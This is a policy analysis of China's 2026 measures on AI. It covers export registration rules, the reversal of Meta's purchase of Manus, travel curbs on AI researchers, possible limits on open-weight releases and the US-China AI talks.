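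The catalogue was still a draft on November 20, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). But since October 16, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including deals already in progress. They must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it to foreigners or come under foreign control. For now, registration gives officials information but no new power to refuse exports.

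### The reversal of the Manus sale

The requirement to register changes of control follows the case of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web, writes software and produces reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it on December 29, 2025, for about $2 billion.

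On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the announcement as a one-line statement. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had also barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while they investigated. The travel ban probably gave Beijing more influence over Manus, a Singaporean company, and its American buyer than the order alone did.

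The order undid Meta's purchase of Manus. In June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the sale. It resumed independent operations under its founders on September 1, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*. In October, it reportedly raised more than $500 million.

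Beijing's order did more to reverse Meta's ownership of Manus than to recover the company's capability. Meta had owned Manus for four months and had begun integrating it, so Meta's engineers could have learned a good deal about how the agent worked. Most of Manus's employees were already in Singapore. Manus also ran partly on Anthropic's Claude when it launched, so its value was mainly in its team and software rather than in a frontier model that China needed to keep. The case matters more as a warning to other Chinese founders that moving to Singapore may not free them to sell to an American company.

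### Keeping researchers in the country

China has also begun to restrict foreign travel by people who know how to build advanced AI. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than their rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

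Separate rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). These rules are public, but the reports about travel approval rely on anonymous sources. Nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval.

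Travel limits address what researchers know, which export licenses barely cover. The United States has no comparable general control on AI researchers. Travel limits don't stop an engineer in Beijing from explaining a method over the phone or publishing it in a paper. They may also backfire, since Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop.

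### Whether China will stop publishing weights

A ban on publishing weights would affect foreign users much more than any of these measures would. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that the limits might apply only to future models.

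Later that month, President Xi Jinping called in a speech for encouraging open source and for security and control. Many people thought his support for open source settled the matter, but Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with control. The October draft fits that reading. An automatic license is easy to get, but requiring developers to apply for one before publishing a new model would give officials advance notice of the release, and they could later make the license harder to get.

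Developers have become more cautious since the draft appeared. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen without weights and Tencent removed some cyber abilities from its Hy4 model before release. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the government. Alibaba had already kept its best model private in the spring, probably for commercial reasons, while its competitors kept publishing theirs. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop the releases without yet stopping them.

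If China stopped releasing open model weights, countries with national models built on Qwen or DeepSeek could keep using them but would fall further behind each year. The same would be true of foreign developers that use open Chinese models to automate their research. For now, China's controls keep ownership, unpublished methods and some important people in the country, but much of the capability goes abroad through the openly released weights.

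### The autumn talks with the United States

In September 2026, the United States and China launched a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News' *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. Nothing announced so far commits either country to share its models, relax its export controls or limit automated AI research. In July, Li (2026) had written in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that the coming dialogue didn't mean tensions were easing, since both governments were tightening control over frontier AI. China published its draft catalogue in October, and the United States restricted chip rentals in November.

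The crisis line could still be useful if one government suspected the other of automating its AI research. Officials could ask about it before considering sabotage, though they would have no agreed way to check the answer.
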